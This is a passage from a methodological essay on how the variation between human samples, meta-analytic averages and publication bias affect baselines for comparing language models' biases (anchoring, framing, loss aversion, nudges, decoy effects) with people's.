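| Anchoring, population of Chicago | 2.00 | 0.36 | 75% | 1.30 to 2.70 | 0.96 to 3.04 |
| Anchoring, babies born per day in the US | 2.53 | 0.30 | 65% | 1.95 to 3.11 | 1.57 to 3.49 |
| Anchoring, San Francisco to New York | 1.21 | 0.15 | 40% | 0.91 to 1.51 | 0.60 to 1.82 |
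| Gain and loss framing, disease problem | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.66 to 0.66 | 0.26 to 1.06 |
| Sunk costs, football ticket | 0.29 | 0.05 | 9% | 0.19 to 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.57 |

(Klein and colleagues' own table attaches the four I² values for anchoring to different questions. The spread of their site results fits the labels used here.)

For the question about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the same calculation as in the invented example gives an interval of 1.21 ± 1.96 × 0.152, or 0.91 to 1.51. Klein and colleagues' site averages suggest a standard error of about 0.05 for the mean, and including it widens the interval only to 0.90 to 1.52. A model with a d of 1.40 would be above the average sample but within the human range. If the true tau were at the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.064, the range would shrink to 1.08 to 1.34 and the same model would fall outside it. Even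 with data from more than 5,000 people, it would be uncertain whether this model is within the human range.

For anchoring, the choice of question matters at least as much as the choice of sample. The averages for the four questions range from 1.21 to 2.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. That is larger than the spread between sites for every question except Everest, though four questions are too few for a precise estimate. A researcher who asked a model about Everest but took the human number from the distance question would be off by 1.2, about eight times the spread between samples on the distance question.

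Klein and colleagues suggest that the anchoring results varied because some samples knew more about Everest, Chicago or New York than others did. People who know the height of Everest don't need the anchor. This would also explain why the disease problem gave such similar results across samples, since it is fictional and everyone gets the same facts with the question.

The estimated tau for the disease problem is practically zero, which would make the human baseline the same in every comparable sample, but its upper limit is 0.205. If the choices divide about evenly overall, the human d of 0.66 is a gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 41 for GPT-4o. If tau is zero, GPT-4o was more biased on this problem than practically any comparable group of people would be. If tau is near its upper limit, the prediction interval for people runs from about 12 to 45 points, which includes GPT-4o.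 It also includes the 19-point gap among Chandramouli and Gernand's students but not the 50-point gap among the 1981 students, although the confidence interval for that gap reaches down to 40.

The mean in the table is 0.66, while Klein and colleagues give 0.60 for the same answers, because percentages can be converted to d in more than one way. Klein and colleagues' figure matches a conversion from the correlation between wording and choice. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues used the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an answer under the two wordings. The two methods give similar results when people divide evenly between the answers, but the results differ more when one answer is rare. For a question about how much television people watch, they give 0.49 and 0.88. That gap of 0.39, which has nothing to do with the participants, is more than twice the estimated spread between sites, 0.155.

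### How far the low variation reaches

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues looked at 68 effects from 13 multi-site projects. For 48 of the effects (71%), the variation between samples was not statistically significant. They conclude that small changes in the sample or setting are unlikely to explain why a replication in social or cognitive psychology fails. This supports borrowing a human baseline from another sample, but less strongly than it first appears.

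One reason is statistical power, the chance of detecting variation that exists, which averaged 90% for medium heterogeneity but only 43% for small heterogeneity. A result of "no significant variation" therefore often doesn't rule out variation large enough to change a comparison with a model, as with the disease problem.

The other reason is that many of the 68 effects are close to zero, and effects that small have little room to vary. Among 22 effects that were indistinguishable from zero, the average tau was 0.018. Across the 43 effects that Olsson-Collentine and colleagues could compare in units of d, effect size and tau correlated at 0.77, or 0.74 without the anchoring questions. Researchers who test models mostly choose well-established human biases, which are the ones most likely to differ in size between samples. The disease problem is an exception, with a large effect and no detectable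 variation.

Imperfect measurement alone could partly explain why larger effects vary more between samples. Suppose noise in a questionnaire reduces the measured correlation to 60%, 70% or 80% of its true value, depending on the sample. A true correlation of 0.30 would then be measured as 0.18, 0.21 or 0.24, and a true correlation of 0.50 as 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40. The larger correlation varies more even though the underlying psychology is the same in all three samples. The cause makes little difference to a researcher who uses one of these results as a human baseline, because the noise affects the measured value either way.

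Critics of the Many Labs projects draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. McShane, Tackett and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, argue that no psychological study can exactly repeat another, so effect sizes will always vary. As Olsson-Collentine and colleagues recount the argument, variation should be smallest in a project where every site follows one protocol, so finding some even there suggests much more elsewhere. Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, reply to Many Labs 2 that the variation it found does matter for failed replications, statistical power and theory.

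The two sides disagree less than it seems. McShane accepts that variation in multi-site projects should be much smaller than in ordinary meta-analyses, which combine studies with different procedures. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that Many Labs 1 could not capture all cultural variation, since most of its samples came from fairly Western, rich and educated societies. The low taus are good evidence that results vary little between groups of students or online volunteers, but weak evidence about physicians, pensioners or people who have never filled in a psychology questionnaire.

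Many Labs 2 included many more countries, and Klein and colleagues found little difference between Western and less Western cultures in an exploratory comparison. But its participants were still young, with an average age of about 23, and nearly two-thirds were women. When asked about a moral dilemma involving a runaway train, well over half of those who answered said they already knew this kind of problem. The effect size was 1.20 for them and 1.47 for those who did not know it.

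One test in Many Labs 2 shows how badly an average can misrepresent particular groups. Participants saw a map of an imaginary city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. Overall, they placed the rich person further north, with a d of 0.40. The effect was much stronger among Americans (1.03), while people in Hong Kong, where wealth is concentrated in the south of the city, placed the rich person further south (−0.55). A model with a d of 0.40 would match the pooled human result but neither of these two groups. The test measures associations rather than a classic judgment bias, and Klein and colleagues included it partly because they expected the results to vary, but it shows that even the direction of an effect can differ between countries when the answer depends on local experience.

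Choices between gambles depend less on local knowledge. In a replication published in 2020, 4,098 people in 19 countries answered 17 of the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, in 13 languages and with updated sums of money. The original biases appear as contrasts between pairs of questions, and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated in the combined data, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The framing contrast, which Bini and colleagues adapted for models using gifts of $1,000 and $2,000, held in all 19 countries. The reflection effect, a switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses, was the weakest, and one of the question pairs that test it replicated in only 16% of the countries.

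Answers to all 17 questions varied between countries by more than chance. The contrasts between paired questions were somewhat steadier, and four of the 13 showed no significant variation. People in a generally cautious country may choose the safe option more often in both questions of a pair, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared caution. A measured bias can therefore generalize across countries better than the percentages used to calculate it. The samples differed in more than nationality, however, because some countries relied on paid online participants and others on volunteers. On three questions, the paid participants leaned the opposite way from what prospect theory predicts.

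All of these projects kept the wording as constant as translation and local prices allowed, so their taus exclude variation from asking the question differently. That omission is serious for gain and loss framing because, according to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, even the direction of the effect depends on how fully the options are described and whether the descriptions match. The near-zero tau for the disease problem applies to one particular wording, so a researcher who rewrites the problem for a model can no longer rely on that tau.

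## What a meta-analytic average of a human bias represents

A researcher who rewrites the disease problem for a model might take the human number from a meta-analysis, which covers the different wordings that a multi-site replication leaves out. The analysts collect every study of an effect that meets their criteria, convert the results to a common unit such as d, and average them. They can't control how the original teams ran their studies, so one team may have paid students in a laboratory while another asked farmers about imaginary money. Replication Index, a blog on research methods, notes that experimental psychologists rarely repeat a procedure exactly, yet most meta-analyses have focused on a single average.

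That average is closer to the result of a typical study than to the behaviour of a typical person. In a random-effects meta-analysis, each study usually gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2},$$

where σ_i² is the study's sampling variance and τ is the heterogeneity. If tau is large, it swamps the sampling variance and all studies count almost equally. With a tau of 0.77, a study of 10,000 people gets only about 7% more weight than a study of 100. The result therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers chose to run and which of them journals chose to print.

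### Anchoring: one label for many tasks

Anchoring has a measure of its own. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman had one group, the calibration group, estimate a set of quantities without any anchor. They then set a low and a high anchor for each question at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, and asked other people to compare the true value with an anchor before giving an estimate. The anchoring index is the shift in the estimates as a share of the distance between the anchors:

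$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median after high anchor} - \text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Kahneman gives an example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), using averages instead of medians. Some visitors to a San Francisco museum considered whether the tallest redwood was more or less than 1,200 feet high, and others considered whether it was more or less than 180 feet. The two groups' average estimates were 844 and 282 feet, so the index was 562 / 1,020, or 0.55.

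Unlike d, the index does not depend on how much the answers vary within each group. Suppose people's redwood estimates had a standard deviation of 400 feet and a model's had one of 50 feet. The same 562-foot shift would give a d of 1.4 for the people and 11.2 for the model, but an index of 0.55 for both.

A weakness of the index is that it depends on how far apart the anchors are. If a high anchor of 5,000 feet raised the average estimate to 1,500, the shift would more than double, but the index would fall to 0.25. Setting the anchors at fixed percentiles avoids much of this problem. *Anchoring in Payment* supports that choice with 16 field studies of "pay what you want" pricing, involving almost 22,000 people. The gap between the anchors' positions in the distribution of payments predicted anchoring much better than the gap in money.

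The largest summary of this literature, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, uses Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. Across 2,601 effect sizes, the average g is 0.825, with a confidence interval of 0.765 to 0.884. But I² is 94%. If the typical comparison involved about 100 people, that implies a tau of about 0.77 and a prediction interval from −0.7 to 2.3. The lower end is probably due partly to assuming a bell curve, since few researchers would expect a strong reversed anchoring effect. Even so, the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular anchoring question. All five Many Labs results were far from it, at 0.04 for the phone's name and 1.21 or more for the other four questions.

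Much of the variation comes from how relevant the anchor is. According to *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the effect is smaller or absent when people just happen to see a number, when the number measures something different from what they are estimating, and when it is random. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version, also reports that people who know more about a topic show less anchoring.

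*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested such features with 1,968 people. A metastudy is one large experiment made of many small ones, in which the researchers themselves vary several features of the task. More extreme anchors increased the anchoring effect. Anchors that gave less information about the right answer reduced it, and people who felt they knew more about the subject shifted less toward the anchor.

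If an experimenter tells a model that the anchor came from a roulette wheel, the human baseline should come from studies with random anchors, where the effect may be close to zero. Using the overall average of 0.825 instead would make the model look less biased relative to people than it is.

None of these averages can show that a model is more anchored than most individual people. That claim requires ranking people by how strongly anchors affect them, but *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, found that most measures of this susceptibility have very low reliability, based on more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

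### Framing: 0.31 or 0.52

*A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes two meta-analyses that found quite different averages from much the same framing studies. In 1998, Kühberger pooled more than 200 effect sizes from about 30,000 people and found an average d of 0.31. In *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect*, Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the data to correct for publication bias, the tendency of significant results to be published more often than others. The correction raised the average to 0.52.

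They used p-curve, which looks only at statistically significant results. If an effect is real and the studies are large enough to detect it, many of the significant p-values fall far below 0.05. If there is no effect, they spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect from the distribution of these p-values, and the estimate does not depend on how many non-significant results are missing.

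Kühberger takes the upward correction as a sign that framing research has no publication bias. But p-curve can also raise an average because the studies differ. Suppose that half of all framing tasks have a true d of 0.6 and half have no effect, and that each study tests 100 people. The true average is 0.30. About 85% of the studies with a real effect will reach significance, but very few of the others will, so p-curve will give an estimate close to 0.6. The average of 0.30 would be correct for all framing tasks, and the p-curve estimate would be correct for the tasks that have an effect. The actual figures of 0.31 and 0.52 may differ for the same reason.

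The estimates agree much better for problems that closely resemble the disease problem. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 such studies, Kühberger and his colleagues found that 63% of people chose the sure option when the problem described gains and 41% when it described losses, a gap of 22 points. Over 100,000 people in 49 countries answered the original problem in a survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect was a Cohen's h of 0.61, or about 30 points if choices divide evenly, which is almost the same as in Many Labs 1.

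DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues, in *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies*, went further by varying the problem itself. As Kühberger describes it, their experiment used problems about human lives, money, animals and crops, with different amounts, 13 probabilities and several layouts. The framing effect persisted across almost all of these changes and averaged about 26 points.

This is probably the best published match for Chandramouli and Gernand's test, and their students' gap of 19 points is not far below it.

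The averages soon stop being useful as tasks become less like the disease problem. Across the designs that Steiger and Kühberger compared, d ranged from 0.16 to 0.91. Kühberger also cites reviews that found an effect of about 0.10 for persuasive messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting. For moral judgments, McDonald and colleagues (2021) found an average d of 0.50 when different people read each wording, along with evidence of publication bias.

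An average can even fall between two results and match neither. A meta-analysis of how framing affects people's views of food, which Kühberger also cites, gives an overall d of 0.47, but the effect was 0.82 for attitudes and 0.05 for intentions. A model tested on purchase intentions and compared with the 0.47 average would look much less biased than people, even if framing shifted its answers exactly as much as theirs.

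### Loss aversion: 1.31 or 1.955

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Researchers usually measure it with the coefficient λ (lambda), the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. In the simplest case, someone with a λ of 2 will accept a coin flip in which they could lose $100 only if they could also win at least $200.

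For years, many economists used a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25, the median Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992 for 25 graduate students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. But Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found an average of 1.31.

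A model with a λ of 1.6 would be less loss averse than people by the first average and more loss averse by the second.

The two teams averaged different things. Brown and colleagues accepted any study that estimated λ, including surveys, share prices and television game shows, and generally used the numbers as reported. Walasek and colleagues accepted only published experiments with available raw data in which people chose among gambles with both gains and losses. That left 19 estimates, which they recalculated with a single version of prospect theory. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) attributes the gap between the averages to these differences in literature, task and model. It also notes that only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

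A meta-analytic average also depends on whether each study reports its participants' mean or median λ, since a few people with an extreme λ can pull the mean far above the median. Brown and colleagues' working paper (2021) includes 85 cases with both figures for the same people. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians averaged 1.71.

The true λ varies widely between papers. The working paper gives a tau of 0.74 and models the true values with a skewed (log-normal) distribution. This implies that 95% of comparable papers would have a true λ between about 0.9, which weights gains slightly more than losses, and 3.8, which weights losses almost four times as much as gains.

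Zeif and Yechiam's experiments show how much of this spread can come from the questions alone. Many studies use a list of gambles in which most of the possible losses are smaller than the gain. In one such list, each gamble paired a possible gain of $100 with a possible loss of $10, $25, $50 or $100. Someone who answered at random would have an average λ above 3 on this list, so careless answers look like loss aversion.

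First, 400 online participants responded to two existing lists of gambles. The average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.46 for a lottery with a prize of 6 and losses of 2 to 7, and 2.38 for investments with losses of up to $100. Another 401 participants then saw a balanced lottery, with a gain of $6 and losses from $4 to $8 in random order. Their average λ was 0.92, so loss aversion had disappeared. With symmetrical gambles, it returned as the stakes grew, and λ reached 1.54 at about $100. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* similarly reports that changing the range of gains and losses on offer made loss aversion vanish or reverse.

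| Source of the human number | What it describes | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | Median of 25 graduate students | 2.25 |
| Brown and colleagues | Average over 150 articles | 1.955 |
| Walasek and colleagues | Average of 19 recalculated estimates | 1.31 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, unbalanced investments | Online participants, losses up to $100 | 2.38 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, balanced lottery | Online participants, losses of $4 to $8 | 0.92 |

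The last two rows come from the same online recruitment service, so the matching row is a better baseline than either meta-analysis for a researcher who tests a model on one of these lists.

### Which results reach print

Publication bias distorts an average most when studies are small. Suppose a bias has a true d of 0.20 and each study tests 50 people, 25 per condition. A result must then reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, every published effect, and therefore the meta-analytic average, will be at least about 0.57, almost three times the true value. Adding more such studies narrows the confidence interval but doesn't bring the average closer to 0.20.

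Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, checked for this kind of inflation in 15 effects that had both a meta-analysis and a multi-site replication. The replication teams had committed to their methods in advance and reported all their results. The estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 pairs. On average, the meta-analytic effects were almost three times as large as the replication effects. Three statistical corrections for publication bias did not substantially improve the match.

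The most extreme cases involve effects that may not exist. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) cites ego depletion, the idea that willpower runs out with use. A simple average of published studies suggested an effect of 0.6, but corrected analyses and credible replications put it below 0.1.

Dividing every meta-analytic average by three would be a mistake for the biases in this section. The average for framing was 0.31 in 1998, compared with 0.60 in Many Labs 1, and the average for anchoring is 0.825, compared with 1.21 or more in replications. The meta-analytic averages are smaller in both cases, most likely because the replication teams chose a few strong, classic problems while the meta-analyses also include weaker variants. Publication bias may still inflate these averages, but the choice of tasks can easily have a larger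 effect.

The evidence of publication bias in loss aversion research is modest. Brown and colleagues found that unpublished papers gave a λ of roughly 1.7, about 0.28 lower than published ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and they had only 20 unpublished papers.

The dispute over nudges shows how widely two readings of the same studies can differ. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or changing the price much. Making one option the default is an example. Many nudges rely on cognitive biases, so their average effect is a tempting baseline for how easily presentation sways people. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that Mertens and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43.

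Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed those data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined many statistical models of how results might come to be published, giving more weight to the models that fitted the data better. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. An average near zero can include some nudges that work well and many that do nothing, so the title does not mean that no nudge works. But the two estimates give very different baselines. A model with a d of 0.20 would be half as easy to nudge as people by the original estimate and five times as easy by the corrected one.

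Statistical corrections always rest on assumptions about the missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, had a more direct check because they obtained the results of all the trials run by two large American nudge units, including those that never became journal articles. These units test nudges for government agencies, and their 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

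DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. The 8.7-point figure is therefore too high even for the kinds of nudge that academics test, while the 1.4-point figure applies to the kinds that government agencies were willing and able to try. The 1.4-point figure is the better baseline for a letter from a city government, but not for a new default on a website.

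### Predicting the human effect under stated conditions

Meta-regression offers a way to use a varied literature without reducing it to one number. It estimates how the effect changes with features of the studies, called moderators:

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip} + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau_r^2), \quad e_i \sim N(0, \sigma_i^2)$$

Each x describes a feature of study i, such as whether it paid participants, and each β is the associated change in the effect. u_i is the real variation that the moderators don't explain, with standard deviation τ_r, and e_i is sampling error.

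In an invented example, a meta-regression of anchoring studies gives

$$\hat{d} = 1.00 - 0.50R + 0.20E,$$

where R is 1 if participants know that the anchor is random and E is 1 if the anchor is extreme. A fifth of the studies use random anchors and half use extreme ones, so the overall average is 1.00 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.00. A researcher tests a model with random, extreme anchors and finds a d of 0.85. The model looks less biased than people next to the overall average. But for people under the same conditions, the equation predicts 1.00 − 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so the model now looks more biased.

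The prediction is uncertain too. If τ_r is 0.30 and the standard error of the predicted mean is 0.10, the prediction interval is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.10^2},$$

or 0.08 to 1.32. The model is well inside the range for human samples, and neither "more biased" nor "less biased" has much support.

Brown and colleagues' working paper applies the method to loss aversion. For a benchmark study with features such as a European laboratory, university participants and imaginary money, it predicts a λ of 1.991, with an interval from 1.577 to 2.420. This interval is three times as wide as the one around the overall mean. Specifying the conditions makes the estimate less precise because fewer studies bear on each condition.

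Meta-regression may also explain little of the variation between estimates. All the moderators together accounted for 14.4% of the variance, which would reduce tau by only about 7%. But an earlier meta-analysis by Neumann and Böckenholt, which Brown and colleagues discuss, covered only how consumers choose between brands, and its moderators explained nearly all the variation among 109 estimates. Meta-regression seems to work best when the studies are already fairly similar.

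A broad literature can include almost no studies of a given combination of conditions. Of the 185 studies that Brown and colleagues identified, 91 used university participants, but only three used elderly people and two used rewards related to health. A baseline for how older people weigh losses of health would therefore rest on at most two studies, and perhaps none. The equation would still produce an estimate by adding the coefficient for elderly people to the one for health rewards, but the data could not show whether the two effects are additive.

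Moderators also tend to occur together. Teams that pay their participants may also use different questions, different anchors and more knowledgeable people, and a meta-regression can attribute the effect of one of these differences to payment. This may well have happened with anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates payment for accuracy with smaller effects, but payment made little or no difference in the metastudy, where the experimenters controlled it. The same was true of telling people whether the answer lay above or below the anchor. A researcher who lowered the human baseline because a study offered payment might be correcting for an effect that payment doesn't have.

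A model may be tested under conditions that the human literature doesn't cover, where a meta-regression extrapolates linearly from the human data. No meta-analysis has a coefficient for Wang and Redelmeier's synthetic clinicians, for example. The loss aversion estimates also end in 2017, so a meta-regression can't predict how people would answer in 2026 unless their behaviour has stayed the same.

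### When the average is a fair baseline

A meta-analytic average is a fair baseline when the pooled tasks closely resemble the model's task, the remaining variation between studies is small, and estimates free of selective publication agree with it. The classic framing problem nearly meets these conditions. The human gap is between about 22 and 30 points across the meta-analysis, the metastudy and the large surveys. A researcher could reasonably use that range for a similar problem and say that GPT-4o's 41-point gap exceeds it.

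Broader averages can still support a claim about direction. For example, nearly all published estimates of λ are above 1, so it is reasonable to say that a model with a λ of 1.6 is biased in the same direction as most human samples, at least for sizeable stakes.

The averages for anchoring as a whole, for nudges and for loss aversion are poor baselines for judging the size of a model's bias. The anchoring average, for example, combines studies that used random anchors with studies that used informative ones, and the participants differed in how much they knew about the questions, so it doesn't describe how any group of people did on an actual test. If a model's λ comes from a particular list of gambles, the researcher can give that list to a few hundred people, as Zeif and Yechiam did, and measure λ for identifiable people doing the same task.

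## The decoy effect in people: failed replications, replies and a large new test

Researchers largely agree that framing and anchoring sway people, and mostly debate how much. The evidence for the decoy effect is more mixed. In 2014, two teams reported dozens of failed attempts to produce it and doubted that it matters in ordinary shopping. In 2025, a test with more than 2,000 people found it in nearly every condition. Choosing a human baseline for this bias requires knowing why the results differ so much.

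### Three beers

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products, each described by two numbers. One set was six-packs of beer, each with a price and an average quality rating out of 100.

| Option | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor is of higher quality, so a sensible person could choose either. The decoy costs the same as the target but is of lower quality, so the target dominates it: the target is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The competitor does not dominate the decoy, because the decoy is cheaper. Nobody has a good reason to buy the decoy, and adding it should not affect the choice between the other two.

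Adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points across beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average increase ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets, and the target's share fell in 6 of the 24 comparisons. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, their choices implied an effect of only 3 points. Huber and colleagues attribute the smaller figure to students repeating their earlier answers.

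The decoy may work by widening the range of quality people see. Without it, the beers' quality runs from 50 to 70, and the competitor's 20-point lead covers the whole range. Adding a beer rated 40 means the same lead covers only two-thirds of the range, so it may seem smaller. If so, a decoy rated 30 should help the target even more. Huber and colleagues tested both kinds of decoy and found the same average gain of 13 points, so the wider range cannot be the whole explanation. People may also compare options in pairs and favour one that is clearly better than another.

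### Relative and absolute share

Only about 2% of the students' choices went to a decoy. When more people choose it, the size of the effect depends on how researchers calculate the target's share. Suppose 100 people split equally between two options. After a decoy is added, 50 choose the target, 40 the competitor and 10 the decoy. The target's absolute share is still 50%, but its share of choices between the two original options rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%.

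A rise in the absolute share is the more striking result because it violates regularity, a condition of most standard models of choice. Regularity requires that adding options never makes an existing option more popular:

$$\Pr(x; A) \ge \Pr(x; B) \quad \text{whenever } x \in A \subseteq B$$

Here Pr(x; A) is the probability of choosing x from the set A, and B is the same set with something added. In the invented example, the target gained on the competitor without violating regularity. If 55 people had chosen the target, both its relative and absolute shares would have risen. Castillo similarly notes that the literature has used the name "attraction effect" for two effects, only one of which violates regularity.

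Most recent studies report the relative share of the target:

$$RST = \frac{n_{target}}{n_{target} + n_{competitor}}$$

A relative share of 0.5 means no decoy effect, provided each of the two main options is the target equally often. Suppose 70% of people prefer the cheaper beer and decoys do nothing. The relative share is 0.7 when the cheaper beer is the target and 0.3 when the better beer is, so the average is 0.5. If decoys raise these figures to 0.75 and 0.35, the average is 0.55.

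Doubling the measure's distance from 0.5 gives the difference between conditions. In the last example, the cheaper beer's share is 75% with its own decoy and 65% with the rival's decoy, a gap of 10 points, which matches 2 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.10. The gain over a choice without any decoy is about half the difference between conditions, so Huber and colleagues' average gain of 9.2 points corresponds to a relative share of about 0.59.

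### Photographs, tastes and brand names

Most demonstrations of the effect have used options like the three beers, with every attribute given as a number. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with more natural products. Some people chose between an apple and an orange, with a mouldy orange as the decoy. Others chose between apartments shown with photographs of the view, where the decoy had a dirty window. Others tasted jelly beans or drinks.

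None of the 19 studies produced a significant decoy effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink made from powder. Adding a half-strength grape drink reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, a reversal that Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. The drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Adding a half-strength cherry drink instead barely changed the share choosing normal cherry, which went from 47% to 48%.

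The target's absolute share fell in 14 of the 19 studies and rose in three, with an average change of about −6 points. Its relative share, calculated from the same percentages, rose in seven studies, with an average change of about −3 points. The choice of measure accounts for some of the apparent repulsion, but neither measure shows a general decoy effect.

Natural products differ from stylized ones in many ways, so Frederick and colleagues also ran experiments that kept the options the same and changed only their presentation. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the second gamble on both counts. When people read the probabilities as numbers, adding the decoy raised the second gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they saw the probabilities as the shaded part of a wheel, the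 share went from 24% to 26%. In another experiment with smaller prizes, it went from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with the wheel.

A significant effect with numbers and a nonsignificant one with a wheel do not by themselves show that the effect depends on the format. The counts from the first experiment give a difference of about 11 percentage points between the two effects, too imprecise to rule out zero. Pooling both experiments gives a difference of about 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 23, so the format probably mattered. Most of the difference comes from choices made without a decoy, where people chose the risky gamble more often with the wheel than with numbers. With a decoy, the risky gamble's share was nearly the same in both formats.

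In experiments with televisions, the size of the decoy effect depended on the measure. About 4,000 people browsing the web answered a question about two or three sets that differed in price and picture quality. When quality was given as a number, the target's absolute share was 29% without a decoy and 28% with one, a change of −1 point, while its relative share rose 4 points, from 29% to 33%. But 16% had picked the decoy, and Frederick and colleagues suspected that many respondents were clicking at random. After they subtracted their estimate of the random answers, the target's share was 10% without the decoy and 23% with it, an effect of 13 points. When photographs replaced the ratings, the decoy barely changed the adjusted share.

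Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 73 sets of options from 23 product classes, and got 11 reliable effects. If decoys never worked, two-sided tests at the 5% level would give about two significant results in the expected direction. Eleven is more than that, but fewer than Yang and Lynn expected from the size of their studies. When pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options, they found effects only as often as expected by chance.

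### Conditions named before or after a failure

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*. They argued that we shouldn't expect a decoy to work if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, don't notice that the target dominates the decoy, differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. On this view, many of the failures are unsurprising. Someone who dislikes grape drinks won't switch to grape because a watery version is also offered, and a mouldy orange may put people off oranges.

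The idea that the effect has limits was not new, since Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) had described the test results as mixed. The conditions are plausible, but they help predict the effect only if researchers can check them before seeing whether the decoy worked.

Dominance is the easiest to check, because researchers can offer people only the target and the decoy. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) did this after an experiment with scarf fabrics. Of 1,496 participants, 577 preferred the supposed decoy and another 100 couldn't decide, so nearly half didn't prefer the target. A small pilot study could have revealed this. However, unnoticed dominance is a poor explanation for the probability wheel results, since only one of the 324 people offered the decoy in that format chose it.

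Prior preferences are harder to judge, because an even split in a group can hide firm opinions. Half the participants may love cherry and the other half grape, so that no decoy will change anyone's choice. A lopsided split is not a reliable sign of firm opinions either. In the 1982 experiment, people split 75 to 25 without a decoy on both the lotteries and the television sets, but the average decoy effect was 2 points for the lotteries and 16 for the television sets. It would be better to ask each person how large a discount would make them switch.

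Strong feelings about the decoy are the most troublesome condition. A decoy has to be bad enough that people notice it is inferior, but not so bad that it makes the target less appealing. Unless researchers set these limits in advance, they can always blame a failed replication on a decoy that was too good or too disgusting.

The conditions must apply to successes as well. If researchers check whether the products were suitable only when a decoy fails, they will exclude studies with unsuitable products that found no effect but keep those that happened to find one. The remaining studies will then exaggerate the human bias.

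Even if these arguments fully defended the effect, part of Frederick and colleagues' criticism would remain. The effect could be real but rare in shops if shoppers usually have firm preferences and seldom see one product clearly dominate another. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 ways in which the set of products on offer can change preferences, including the decoy effect. The tests had become more realistic, but their realism was still low overall. The most serious problem was that so many choices had no economic consequences for the participants. The decoy effect was still among the best supported of the 15 under realistic conditions.

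### Pictures that show quantities

Honeybees and even slime moulds show decoy effects without being able to read numbers, so it is odd that people should need numbers to show them. Brendl and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on whether people can perceive an attribute as an amount. For example, one bottle can look twice as large as another, but the difference between a green bottle and a red one is not a difference in amount.

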